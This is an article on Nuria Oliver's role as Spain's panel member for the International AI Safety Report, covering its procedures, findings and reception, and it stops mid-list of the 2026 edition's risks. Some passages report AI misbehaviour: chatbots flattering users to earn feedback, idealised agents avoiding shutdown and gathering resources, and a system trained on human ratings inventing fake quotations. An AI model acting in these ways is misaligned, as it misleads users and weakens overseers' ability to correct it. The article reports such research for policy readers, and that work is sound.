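# Nuria Oliver's role in the International AI Safety Report

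## How the report is made and what a panel member does

Nuria Oliver is a Spanish computer scientist and a member of the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, a periodic survey of what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, updated in July 2025, lists "Nuria Oliver, Director, ELLIS Alicante" as the panel member for Spain. The panel comments on drafts and advises the report's Chair, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, but it cannot approve or block the text.

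The three main versions so far are an interim report from May 2024, a first full edition from January 2025 (the 2025 Report) and a second from February 2026 (the 2026 Report). The first two name Oliver in their contributor lists. The 2026 Report's list gives only the countries and organisations that nominated members, including Spain, and links to the names online.

### The mandate from Bletchley Park

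The project began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement from the summit's second day, the countries present agreed to support a report on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models of the time. The UK commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair the report and agreed to provide a secretariat. Two limits date from this statement: the report would summarise existing research without producing its own, and it would make no policy recommendations. The statement also provided for an advisory panel of representatives from the countries at the summit and from partner countries. Spain had a seat on the panel because it had attended the summit.

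The government announced the panel on 1 February 2024, with 32 members from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had a seat by the time of the 2025 Report.

Every edition is about general-purpose AI, which means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), distinguishes a model, the mathematical engine, from a system, the product that developers build around it. For example, GPT-4 is a model and the ChatGPT app is a system. A model is general-purpose if it can perform many kinds of task or if developers can adapt it to do so. A model that handles many different tasks within one field, such as structural biology, also qualifies. A system is general-purpose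 if it runs on a general-purpose model, or on a specialised model that developers derived from one. "Narrow AI" does not qualify because it performs only one task or a few very similar ones, although the interim report acknowledges that narrow systems in medicine, advertising and banking can do serious harm. General-purpose AI is also a much less demanding standard than artificial general intelligence, a possible future system that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks.

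The International AI Safety Report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Bengio says so in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his own site, and the UK government's press release introducing the report's panel, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, also cites the IPCC's practice. Both the IPCC and the AI report synthesize published science for governments, but no government approves the AI report's text. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that representatives of 195 governments must approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, in a process that typically takes five to seven years.

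Oliver came to the panel from academic and industrial research. According to her biography in the magazine Barcelona Metròpolis, she has a degree in telecommunications engineering from the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, a doctorate in AI from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and more than 180 scientific publications. She co-founded and directs ELLIS Alicante, and is a vice-president of ELLIS, the European research network to which it belongs. The institute studies algorithmic fairness and transparency, privacy, and the social impact of AI, among other subjects. De Miguel (2024) describes it as a non-profit private foundation in *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety*, the institute's announcement of her appointment in February 2024, and puts her experience in "human-centric AI", roughly AI designed around the people it affects,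 at more than 25 years.

### From first draft to final text

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety: Principles and Procedures* (2024) sets the rules for making the report. The Chair, Yoshua Bengio, appoints the writing group, which drafts the text, and a separate group of senior advisers, who support the writers. He has the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, down to the wording. The secretariat is based in the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), with colleagues at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal where Bengio works.

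In the 2026 Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how an edition takes shape:

1. A writing team of more than 30 people drafts the text. For this edition two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, worked with the Chair and a set of chapter leads.
2. Specialists from outside the team review the early drafts.
3. A consolidated draft goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, to the senior advisers, and to representatives of industry and civil society.
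4. The writers, the chapter leads, the lead writers and the Chair consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate".

Oliver takes part in the third step, as one of many reviewers. The reviewers of the 2026 Report included 24 senior advisers, about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The phrase "where appropriate" means that the writers have to consider a panel member's comment but can reject it.

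The interim report had fewer reviewers. Bengio deliberately excluded companies, to avoid conflicts of interest, and took comments from only a few civil society groups. The panel also contributed before the full draft was written. In his foreword, Bengio thanks its members for "initially shaping the report's scope" and then for their feedback on that draft. Shaping the scope was arguably the more valuable opportunity, since comments on wording can do little for a subject the Chair has already ruled out.

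Under the rules, the panel should meet at least twice while each report is being developed, with Bengio presiding. Members give feedback on drafts, and the secretariat collates their comments and coordinates the edits. Besides advising the Chair, members have a second duty, according to the UK government, to share and promote the findings in their own countries. For Oliver that country is Spain, and de Miguel says the purpose is to help policymakers and technologists there make informed decisions. The two duties fit together a little awkwardly, because members promote a text whose final content someone else decided.

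Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 Report that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. A member can therefore describe the evidence on cyberattacks, for example, to her government and remain within the role. If she argues for a particular law, she does so as a researcher or a citizen, without the panel's endorsement.

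Each country decides whom to nominate, and under the rules the membership is to be reviewed after every summit, so a seat is not permanent. For the 2026 Report, 29 nations and three international organisations each nominated a member (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

### When a member disagrees

Under the principles and procedures, the Chair and the secretariat are to work towards consensus among panel members on the content. If members do not reach consensus in meetings, the Chair decides. Members then receive a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

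One member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, took up the offer in the interim report. On a page headed "Differing views", he objected that the general tone was "excessively negative" and could give policymakers the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He also asked that future versions cover the role of fundamental-rights assessments before developers build and deploy a system. Oliver recorded no differing view. The 2025 Report's table of contents lists no "Differing views" page.

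Her silence does not necessarily mean that she fully agreed. The offer comes at the end of the process, so a member whose objections the writers have already met has nothing left to record, and a member with a modest reservation may think it too minor for a public note. We can't tell whether either applies to Oliver, because the published editions do not attribute review comments to individuals. There is some evidence that the page understates how much people disagreed. In the same interim report, the contributors say they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Some of that disagreement will have been among writers and senior advisers, who had no such page, but one name under "Differing views" is still very few for a panel of 32.

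The government wrote these rules only for the interim report and the 2025 Report, and provided for a review before any later edition. The option to dissent seems to still apply, because the July 2025 version of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) overview page mentions it, and work on the 2026 Report had begun by then.

### Whether governments can steer the text

Governments choose the panel, so they might use it to soften passages they dislike. This worry has some basis. Judging by job titles on the July 2025 list, about 17 of the 31 members then in post worked for a ministry, a state authority or an international organisation (two more seats were vacant). The US member was a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce, and the French member was the country's national coordinator for AI. Most of the rest came from universities, research bodies and companies;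 Japan's nominee was the chief technology officer of Sony.

Oliver heads a private foundation, so she belongs with the researchers rather than the officials, though the distinction is not sharp. According to Barcelona Metròpolis, she advises the European Commission and governments on AI, and she owes her seat to a national nomination, as the officials do. As the head of a foundation, she was less likely to bring a ministry's instructions, but she may still have taken the Spanish government's concerns into account.

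The better safeguard is that the writers, under the Chair, had full discretion over the content of all three versions. A nominee who wants a sentence changed has to persuade them, whereas in the IPCC a government can contest the sentence itself. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions in pursuit of political compromise. The AI report's rules prevent nominees from forcing such a compromise.

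The UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) goes further, stating that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Taken literally, this cannot be right, because government employees on the panel and companies read and commented on drafts, and the page itself states that the Chair and writers considered all feedback and included it where needed. Bengio credited the panel's comments with having "broadened and strengthened" the interim report. The rules deny governments control over the report but let them influence it by argument. Because the comments are not published, outsiders cannot check whether an official's arguments counted for more than a professor's.

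The UK commissioned the report and houses the secretariat through which the panel's comments pass. Pouget and colleagues write that the UK set the procedures unilaterally, while the UK government says the Chair and the panel agreed on them. The two accounts may be compatible, because the procedures came out on the same day as the names of the panel's members, which suggests that members assented to a text British officials had largely prepared. The procedures gave Bengio, not the UK, the final word.

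This independence has a drawback, because governments are more inclined to accept a document they have helped to write. Pouget and colleagues count policymakers' involvement in drafting as one of the IPCC's strengths, although it is slow. They proposed a broad UN assessment with deep involvement from member states and, in parallel, a quicker annual report on advanced AI led by independent scientists. The UN has since created its own scientific panel, which is separate from the one on which Oliver represents Spain. According to the UN's *Panel Members* page, the UN panel has 40 members, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa.

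### What a name in the contributor list means

Each version opens with a disclaimer. The interim report and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) both state that the text "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of any government that supported the work. The 2026 Report softens this slightly to "does not necessarily represent", which allows that a contributor may agree with the text. Under either wording, a reader cannot present a finding, on job losses or biological weapons for instance, as Oliver's opinion or Spain's. The disclaimer covers even Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for the report.

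The rules on credit support the same conclusion. Under the principles and procedures, the writers and senior advisers "assume shared credit as contributors", but the paragraphs on the panel contain no similar provision for its members.

The 2025 Report makes one statement in the name of everyone who contributed. It begins "We, the experts contributing to this report", and in it the contributors acknowledge continuing disagreements and call the report essential for improving collective understanding of the technology and its potential risks. The statement commits a panel member to the value of producing the report, but to very little about its findings. Evidence of Oliver's opinion of the findings has to come from what she has published or said under her own name.

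## The interim report of May 2024 and her statement on it

Oliver's appointment became public on 1 February 2024, when the UK government listed her as Spain's nominee to the panel. Her institute, ELLIS Alicante, announced it on 19 February. De Miguel, the institute's head of operations, described Oliver's task as providing "expert feedback" on the report and called her participation "fully aligned with the vision and mission" of the institute. The alignment was only partial, because the interim report covered fairness and privacy, which the institute studies, but also cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are not among the topics de Miguel lists.

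The Spanish version, ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver se une al Panel Científico Internacional de Expertos* (2024), adds that the institute was created thanks to support and funding from the Generalitat Valenciana, the regional government, and that its other funders include Intel and the foundation of Banco Sabadell. Neither version quotes Oliver, nor does the short notice that ELLIS (2024) published the same day. Ten days later, Barcelona's city council republished an interview with her, Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Nuria Oliver* (2024). She discussed AI ethics at length in it without mentioning the panel, but the omission means little because the occasion was a science prize.

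The interim report came out on 17 May 2024, a few days before the AI Seoul Summit. Seventy-five experts, including the panel, contributed to it. They described AI as of that spring, when the strongest models included GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. According to Bengio, most experts agreed that these models could hold a conversation, write short programs and solve textbook problems in mathematics and science. Most also agreed that general-purpose AI could not do useful household work through a robot, reliably avoid false statements or develop entirely novel complex ideas. Parts of that description are now well out of date, and the findings are best read as a record of what researchers knew in 2024.

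### Three classes of risk

Bengio and the writers sorted the risks by how the harm comes about. In malicious use, someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm. In a malfunction, the system causes harm its users did not intend. Systemic risks come from the widespread development and adoption of the technology, even if each system does roughly what its makers want.

Fake content was among the best-documented kinds of malicious use. Scammers could use AI to write more convincing phishing messages, and people could make deepfake pornography of others without their consent. The evidence for graver threats was weaker. The writers found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks, and no strong evidence that it helped people make biological weapons. The few available studies did not clearly show that AI made it easier to obtain a pathogen than the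 internet already did. The writers did not take this as reassurance about later models, because researchers had barely assessed future large-scale threats.

Bias was the malfunction with the most evidence behind it. Bengio and his co-writers give the example of a hiring tool trained mostly on younger workers' CVs, which may then undervalue an older applicant's experience. An auditor who checks each group separately might also find that a system treats Asian people fairly and women fairly, even though it is biased against Asian women. The writers also drew on studies of narrow AI, which was otherwise outside the report's scope, because researchers had worked on bias long before chatbots. This part of the report is the closest to the work of Oliver's institute, but there is no evidence of whether she influenced it.

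The interim report's main example of a systemic risk was disruption to the labour market. It cited one estimate that general-purpose AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. "Affect" covers both automating much of a job and changing how a person does it, so these figures are not forecasts of unemployment. Many economists expected new jobs to offset the losses, perhaps completely, though workers who needed to retrain or move could still be unemployed for a time. Market concentration was another systemic risk, because if many banks or hospitals rely on the same few AI systems, a single bug could disrupt them all. The interim report also covered energy use, privacy, copyright and the "AI divide" between countries that develop the technology and those that do not. Bengio wanted the next edition to say more about the divide and the environment.

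### Safeguards without guarantees

The contributors concluded that several technical safeguards helped but none offered strong assurances. Part of the difficulty is that developers create a general-purpose model through a training process rather than programming it line by line. The resulting model can have trillions of numerical parameters, and its developers mostly cannot interpret how it works. They therefore rely on testing it with many inputs, but these spot checks can miss hazards because the model may behave differently with other users or in other circumstances.

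Adversarial training, one of the safety methods available in 2024, generally makes a model more robust. Developers construct "attacks", inputs that make the model misbehave, and then train it to handle them. But they usually need an example of a failure before they can fix it, and there are far too many possible inputs to search. Bengio and his co-authors concluded that attackers could typically get around safeguards with low to moderate effort.

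Another option was to have a person check the system's decisions. According to the interim report, this is essential where the stakes are high but impractical for a chat application with millions of users. A human checker can also lack the necessary expertise or add their own biases.

Reducing bias raised a different problem, because researchers disagreed about what a fair system would be. Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly. Group fairness means equalising a statistic, such as the error rate, across groups such as men and women. These and other definitions can conflict. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, was biased against African Americans by some measures and not by others. Mathematical results suggest that under reasonable assumptions no system can satisfy every definition at once. Some researchers concluded that a completely fair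 system is impossible. Others replied that the conflicts are often small in practice, and that developers can reduce disparities without losing much accuracy. The two positions are partly compatible, since a system that cannot be completely fair might still come close.

### Where the experts disagreed

Bengio and the writers devoted much of the report to disagreements, especially about how fast AI would advance and whether people might lose control of it.

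Some experts thought capabilities could advance slowly, others rapidly or extremely rapidly. They disagreed mainly about whether "scaling" (training models with more computing power and data) and refining existing techniques would be enough for rapid progress. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, and the size of training datasets about 2.5-fold. If those trends continued, some models would be trained by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times as much computing power as the most compute-intensive models published in 2023, using methods 3 to 20 times more efficient.

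Researchers who expected rapid progress saw past gains as real advances in understanding and reasoning. They thought more computing power, and perhaps a few moderate new ideas, could produce AI at or above human level on most cognitive tasks. Sceptics argued that the models still lacked common sense, causal reasoning and a flexible picture of how the world works, and that scale alone could not supply these. If they were right, progress would depend on conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and hard to predict. Researchers also disagreed about whether scaling could continue in practice, given limits on data, chips and electricity. The interim report left the question open.

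"Loss of control" meant future scenarios in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even once they are clearly causing harm. An agent is a system that plans and acts towards goals with little supervision. The contributors broadly agreed that the systems of 2024 were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of this kind. Some experts considered such scenarios implausible for future systems, some considered them likely, and others considered them improbable but severe enough to deserve attention.

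One argument for concern was based on observed behaviour. AI systems sometimes "game" an objective by meeting it in a way the developers did not intend, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's opinion, true or not, because agreement earns better feedback. A more theoretical argument used mathematical models of idealised agents to show that many of them, with enough planning ability, would gather resources and avoid being switched off, because this helps them achieve whatever goal they have. The main weakness of this work is that most of it assumes a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have considerable influence over the goals a real system acquires. Better training methods had also made some of the more capable systems easier to control. Permanently losing control of a system would not necessarily be catastrophic, since computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without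 bringing down the internet.

The contributors had no agreed method for estimating the probability of loss of control, so they could only describe the range of opinion. Bengio and the writers cautioned that expert opinion "cannot replace research". They also suggested that informed people disagreed so widely about risk in general because those people had different expectations of society, such as what steps it would take to limit the dangers and whether those steps would work.

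### What Oliver said about it

Oliver commented on the interim report in *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the press release the UK government issued with it on the day of publication. She called it a "must-read report" that provided "the most comprehensive and balanced view to date" of the risks from general-purpose AI. She described it as a collaborative effort of 30 countries and said it "showcases a global commitment to ensuring their safety", to create secure and beneficial technology for everyone. The release quoted five panel members, with Oliver in the main text and the other four among the supporting quotes at the end.

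In her statement, Oliver committed herself to very little about AI itself. She accepted that general-purpose systems pose risks, but did not name any and took no position on the pace of progress or on loss of control. She also did not say what she had contributed.

Her praise for the report's coverage was also fairly cautious, because with "to date" she compared it only with what came before. Bengio wrote that the short timetable had left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly", which is consistent with Oliver's sentence.

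Calling the report "balanced" is a stronger claim, and it put Oliver publicly at odds with Ciarán Seoighe's note of dissent about the report's tone. She may not have known of his objection when she wrote. Ziv Katzir of Israel also called the report balanced, and praised it for mapping both consensus and open debate.

Her remark about a global commitment is harder to support from the text, because backing a survey of the evidence falls short of committing to make AI safe. In February, Bengio had said in the UK government's announcement of the panel that the countries would "all have a hand in its writing". Like her remark, this was a generous description of the process, suited to the occasion.

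Some contributors used the same few lines to say something more specific, though it would be unfair to expect a full assessment in a press release, where a government naturally prefers endorsements. Yi Zeng, China's panel member, told the UK government he was glad that his "major suggestions" had made it into the report "at different levels". He did not say what they were, so his claim can't be checked, but it shows that a panel member could publicly claim some influence over the text. He also said that the world would not be able to prevent all the risks discussed. Bronwyn Fox of Australia praised the report for acknowledging where experts disagree, and hoped that in later editions Australia would elevate the voices and experience of First Nations peoples.

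Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the report, went further than any of the panel members by calling on public leaders to act and naming bias and disinformation among the harms already happening. Oliver could presumably have mentioned bias too, given her institute's research, but her statement was a single sentence, so the omission is weak evidence about her priorities. Her statement was more like that of Oleksii Molchanovskyi, Ukraine's member, who called the report a "solid foundation" for governments and businesses and didn't mention his own part in it.

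Author lists do not show how much she contributed either, because they differ in how each catalogue treats the advisory panel. HAL, a French research archive, lists the interim report with Bengio as first author and Oliver among the other authors, along with the rest of the panel. A later listing, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), has 44 authors and no panel members. The second list fits the project's own rules on credit better.

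The UK government also published the executive summary in Spanish, as *Informe científico internacional sobre la seguridad de la IA avanzada*, which Oliver could use to promote the findings in Spain. Web searches in Spanish and English turned up no other remark by her on the interim report, but they did not cover social media or newspaper archives, so she may well have said more.

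## The full report of January 2025 and the Paris summit

The UK government published the 2025 Report on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. The report's panel list includes the entry "Spain: Nuria Oliver, ELLIS Alicante". The Social Science Research Council (2025), an American research organisation, has a catalogue record that lists her and other panel members among the report's authors. Neither entry links her to a particular passage.

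The UK government added translations of the executive summary on 18 February, a week after the summit ended. The Spanish one, *Informe internacional sobre la seguridad de la IA* (2025), also lists Oliver, but is roughly translated in places. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and senior adviser to the report, appears as "Eduardo W. Fieltro" (*fieltro* is Spanish for "felt"). Presumably nobody who knew the field proofread the names, which suggests that Oliver did not work on the Spanish version.

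The 2025 Report had 96 contributors, up from 75 for the interim report of May 2024. The government's web page rounds the new figure up to 100. Bengio dropped his earlier rule against company reviewers, and fourteen companies commented on the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI is not on the list, although its models feature heavily in the findings. Nineteen civil society organisations also commented.

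From the autumn of 2024, Oliver and Bengio also led two of the four groups drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Oliver co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright, and Bengio chaired the one on technical risk mitigation.

### Stronger models and a late note

The evidence on dangerous uses had changed most. In May 2024 the Interim Report had found no strong evidence that AI helped people make biological weapons. By December, tests had shown that an AI system could sometimes write better plans for producing such weapons than human experts with internet access. One company responded by raising its assessment of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". In experiments, researchers had also built systems that found and exploited some software vulnerabilities on their own and, with human help, discovered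 an unknown flaw in widely used software. According to the 2025 Report, anyone trying to build a biological weapon would still need substantial resources and expertise, and the risk is difficult to assess fully because much of the relevant research is secret.

Models had improved partly through a new method, "inference scaling", in which developers let a trained model use more computing power on each problem, for example by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps. The International AI Safety Report credits such techniques with the advances in science and programming, where models had reached expert level on some tests. Developers also kept increasing the computing power used in training. If that trend held, by 2030 some models would be trained with 10,000 times as much computing power as the most compute-intensive models of 2023.

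The writers stopped taking evidence on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3. In a note at the front of the report, Bengio wrote that o3 did significantly better than any earlier model on several of the hardest programming and reasoning tests, and beat many human experts on some of them. He added that it had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he had thought out of reach. He took these results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. But OpenAI had released no information about how o3 handled open-ended work, so he could not confirm or rule out major new risks. He asked readers of the risk assessments to remember that AI had improved since the writers finished them.

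Methods of assessing risk were still weak. As in May 2024, developers mostly relied on spot checks, and outside evaluators often lacked the time and the access to models and training data needed for a thorough assessment. The International AI Safety Report found nothing comparable to the numerical risk estimates and guarantees available in other safety-critical fields.

Training on human feedback can also teach a model to make its mistakes harder to spot, because people judge imperfectly. In one study cited in the report, people rated an AI system's summaries under time pressure. The system learned to write more convincing summaries instead of more accurate ones, and often included fake quotations that the raters believed were real.

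### The evidence dilemma

Fast progress and weak tests create what the 2025 Report calls an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may impose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave society unprepared or find it is too late to act. The dilemma is worst for risks that can appear suddenly. The Report's example is academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

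The International AI Safety Report describes two approaches that may ease the problem. Companies and governments can agree in advance on safeguards that apply once certain warning signs appear, or they can require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. Advance agreements work only if tests detect the warning signs in time, and spot checks may not. Requiring evidence of safety puts the burden on the developer, but nobody yet knows how to provide strong assurances for a general-purpose model.

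The dilemma also matters much more for some risks than for others. The report lists scams, sexual images made without consent, unreliable answers, biased outputs and privacy violations as harms that are "already well established". Governments know that biased outputs will occur, for example, but no combination of techniques fully prevents them.

### Bias

Researchers have studied bias by race and gender more than most other kinds. Image generators tend to show pilots as men and hairdressers as women, and they overrepresent white people except in occupations such as pastor or rapper. General-purpose models have also shown racial bias in clinical settings. Between the interim and full reports, researchers found subtler patterns. For instance, language models respond differently to African American Vernacular English than to Standard American English, and some models portray certain social groups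 as less varied than others.

There is less evidence on other kinds of bias. Studies at a leading fairness conference in 2023 were twice as likely to address race and gender as age, although image generators mostly depict adults aged 18 to 40 when the user gives no age. Disability has also received little attention, and most sign-language datasets cover only American Sign Language. Models clearly lean in different political directions, sometimes depending on the language of the prompt, but there is only early evidence that this changes users' opinions.

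The 2025 Report calls the evidence on people with several marginalised identities "nascent and inconclusive". AI models that screen CVs or write news often favoured white women's names over Black women's names. In some studies, however, Black or Hispanic men fared worst, so the disadvantages of each identity do not simply add up.

Bias can enter at almost any stage of development. Training data come largely from digitised books and online text, mostly in English, which leaves out oral traditions and cultures with little presence online. The International AI Safety Report gives the example of a model for expectant mothers in rural Malawi that would not work as expected if it were trained on data from mothers in urban Canada. Data labellers may misread jokes or sarcasm from another culture. Tests can also be skewed, such as MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge that is centred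 on the United States and contains some plainly wrong questions. A developer who cleans up the training data may therefore still build a biased system, and may not notice.

Developers can try to reduce bias by balancing the data before training, changing the training process, or correcting the outputs afterwards. Many companies combine these methods because each has limitations. The International AI Safety Report judges them unreliable overall and warns that some introduce new biases. Human feedback, for example, can pass on the prejudices of the people who give it. Attempts to correct bias can also cause errors. Google's Gemini generated pictures of women of colour as US senators in the 1800s and of ethnically diverse German soldiers in the Second World War, possibly because its developers had tried to ensure diversity without foreseeing such requests.

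It is also unclear when a developer has done enough to reduce bias. Researchers do not agree on how to measure bias, or on how to separate it from legitimate differences, such as a disease that is more common in one population. Conflicting definitions of fairness, also discussed in the interim report, make this harder. The International AI Safety Report still describes large improvements as achievable in practice. It recommends that teams include legal and social as well as technical experts, and that the groups most affected have a say, though it acknowledges that participation may not settle disagreements about values.

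Oliver's institute, ELLIS Alicante, was working on closely related questions. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes research on the tendency to judge people by their looks, a bias that the 2025 Report's chapter does not discuss. Aditya Gulati, then a doctoral student at the institute, tested seven open models that handle both text and images and found that they used attractiveness as an implicit criterion in their decisions. He and his co-authors published the work in 2025, after the writers had stopped taking evidence, so its absence from the chapter does not indicate what Oliver asked for in her comments.

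### Privacy

Some privacy risks come from training. A model can memorise parts of its training data, and academics have reconstructed entire training examples from models. Other risks come from use, because a phone assistant or medical tool may draw on private records to answer a question, and those records can leak. People can also deliberately use AI to invade someone's privacy, for example by identifying an anonymous author from their writing style, or by inferring drug use or sexual preferences from a text even after identifying details have been removed.

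The evidence of actual privacy harm is weaker than the list of "well established" harms suggests. According to the executive summary of the 2025 Report, researchers had not found evidence of widespread privacy violations associated with general-purpose AI. No major AI vendor had reported a high-profile leak of user data, according to the privacy chapter, and this is informative because most jurisdictions require companies to disclose such breaches. But people often never learn that someone has misused their data, and the harm may come long after a company collected the data. The fairest reading is probably that experiments have shown that models can leak personal data, but not how often this happens or how much damage it does. Governments therefore do face a version of the evidence dilemma on privacy.

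The International AI Safety Report is more positive about remedies for privacy risks, at least the simpler ones, than about remedies for bias. It calls removing personal information from training data cost-effective, feasible and effective, although some is always missed. Smaller models can now run on a phone, so the user's data does not have to go to a company's server, but complex tasks are often still sent to one. Dashboards could let people see and control how companies use their data, although this is much harder for data already on the public web.

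Methods with stronger privacy guarantees were further from practical use. With differential privacy, developers add calibrated noise during training, which limits how much a model can learn about any one person while still letting it learn general patterns. This often makes the model less accurate, and the technique is difficult to apply to large models. A possible compromise is to train a model on public data first and then adapt it, with strong privacy protection, to medical or financial records, but developers had rarely tried this.

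Artificially generated data may reveal as much as the original data if they are realistic enough to be very useful. Cryptographic methods can keep a user's data confidential while a model processes them, but most required too much computation for the largest models. Only "confidential computing", a protection built into Nvidia's H100 chips, worked with large models, and it did not secure the whole process.

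### The report in Paris

In a press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the UK government predicted that the report would become "the global handbook on AI safety". In the same release, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, said the findings would "inform crucial discussions" at the summit.

Bengio presented the report at the École normale supérieure in Paris on 6 February. *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025), an AFP story published by The Standard, quotes him as saying there that "proof is steadily appearing of additional risks", including biological attacks and cyberattacks. On 11 February, the second day of the summit, he presented it again at an event organised by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025).

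ELLIS Alicante records that Oliver was an invited panellist at the "AI, Science and Society" conference on 6 and 7 February, to discuss the report. The scientific meeting had 94 speakers and more than 3,800 participants, according to Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025). The programme on the conference website, Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *AI, Science and Society*, includes a talk by Bengio but no session on the report, so her panel may have belonged to a related event that week.

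In *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem that needs*, John McDermid (2025), a senior adviser to the report, described one discussion that followed a presentation by Bengio. He recalled that the participants worried about cybersecurity and the concentration of power in a few organisations, and generally agreed that reducing the risks would take policy as well as science and engineering. He did not name the other speakers, so there is no basis for attributing these views to Oliver.

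Several observers thought the summit gave safety too little attention. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, called the summit "a setback for global AI risk management". Companies had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the organisers left any follow-up out of the programme. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist in Wellington, wrote in *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report* that the report was meant to inform the discussion in Paris, but "that didn't happen".

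The criticism is mostly fair, but the summit did address safety. McDermid spoke on an official panel about trust, governance and industry commitments, and reported that many leading developers published or updated their safety commitments at the summit. The organisers had also chosen a broader agenda, which some researchers wanted. Danielle Allen, a political scientist at Harvard, told the scientific conference that "we must go beyond mere AI safety" and design systems that serve citizens and strengthen democracy.

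Safety had less influence on the outcome. Torchio (2025) reported in *The Paris Summit* that 60 signatories endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that linked the technology to the UN's development goals. The United States and the UK, whose government had commissioned the report, refused to sign the statement, which was the summit's main agreement. In his other set of slides, Knott asked how ideas from the side events could reach the agreements that leaders signed. He counted the conference where Oliver was a panellist among those side events.

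A web search in Spanish found no comment by Oliver on the 2025 Report's findings or on the summit. She may well have made one, since the search was not exhaustive and her institute counted more than 130 media appearances that year. In her letter introducing the institute's annual report, she mentioned the use of AI in conflicts and the spread of disinformation, but not the International AI Safety Report. In November 2025 she moderated a session with Bengio on the risks of AI at a forum in Alicante. ELLIS Alicante lists the event but quotes neither of them.

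## The narrower second edition of 2026 and her own priorities

Oliver stayed on the panel after the Paris summit. The UK government's list of July 2025 still named her as Spain's nominee. She is also one of 92 authors in the catalogue record, which lists the whole panel and which Bengio and colleagues posted on 24 February 2026, three weeks after the 2026 Report came out. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for the launch, describes the report as "backed by" the panel. This is stronger than the report's own wording, which says that members only gave technical feedback.

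Most of her colleagues stayed too. Of the 31 members serving in July 2025, 28 are in the 2026 record, along with four newcomers. Bronwyn Fox held Australia's seat for the 2025 Report, according to TechRound's *global experts unite first international ai safety report*. The seat was vacant in July 2025 and then went to Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency. The Australian government names him on its page about the new edition by Bengio and colleagues. The Independent's *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled* reported that the UK had first nominated Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser. By July 2025, Chris Johnson, the chief scientific adviser at the UK's science and technology department, had replaced her.

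Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, the only member to record a differing view in the interim report, has also left. Aoife McLysaght probably took his seat, and Jonathan Collas probably took France's, but the record does not show which country each member represents.

The United States no longer has a member. Saif M. Khan of the Commerce Department served during the work on the 2025 Report, and his colleague Abby Warren was on the July 2025 list, but the 2026 Report's list of nominating countries omits the US. The US government had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, but it isn't clear that this is why it no longer has a member. American companies and academics still reviewed the draft.

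Between the two full editions, Bengio's team published two shorter Key Updates. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. A non-exhaustive web search found no newer edition or Key Update since February 2026.

### Emerging risks only

The 2026 Report covers fewer subjects than the 2025 Report. It is limited to "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote lists subjects that the 2025 Report addressed and this one does not: bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Eight kinds of risk remain:

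- criminal use of AI-generated content
- influence and manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
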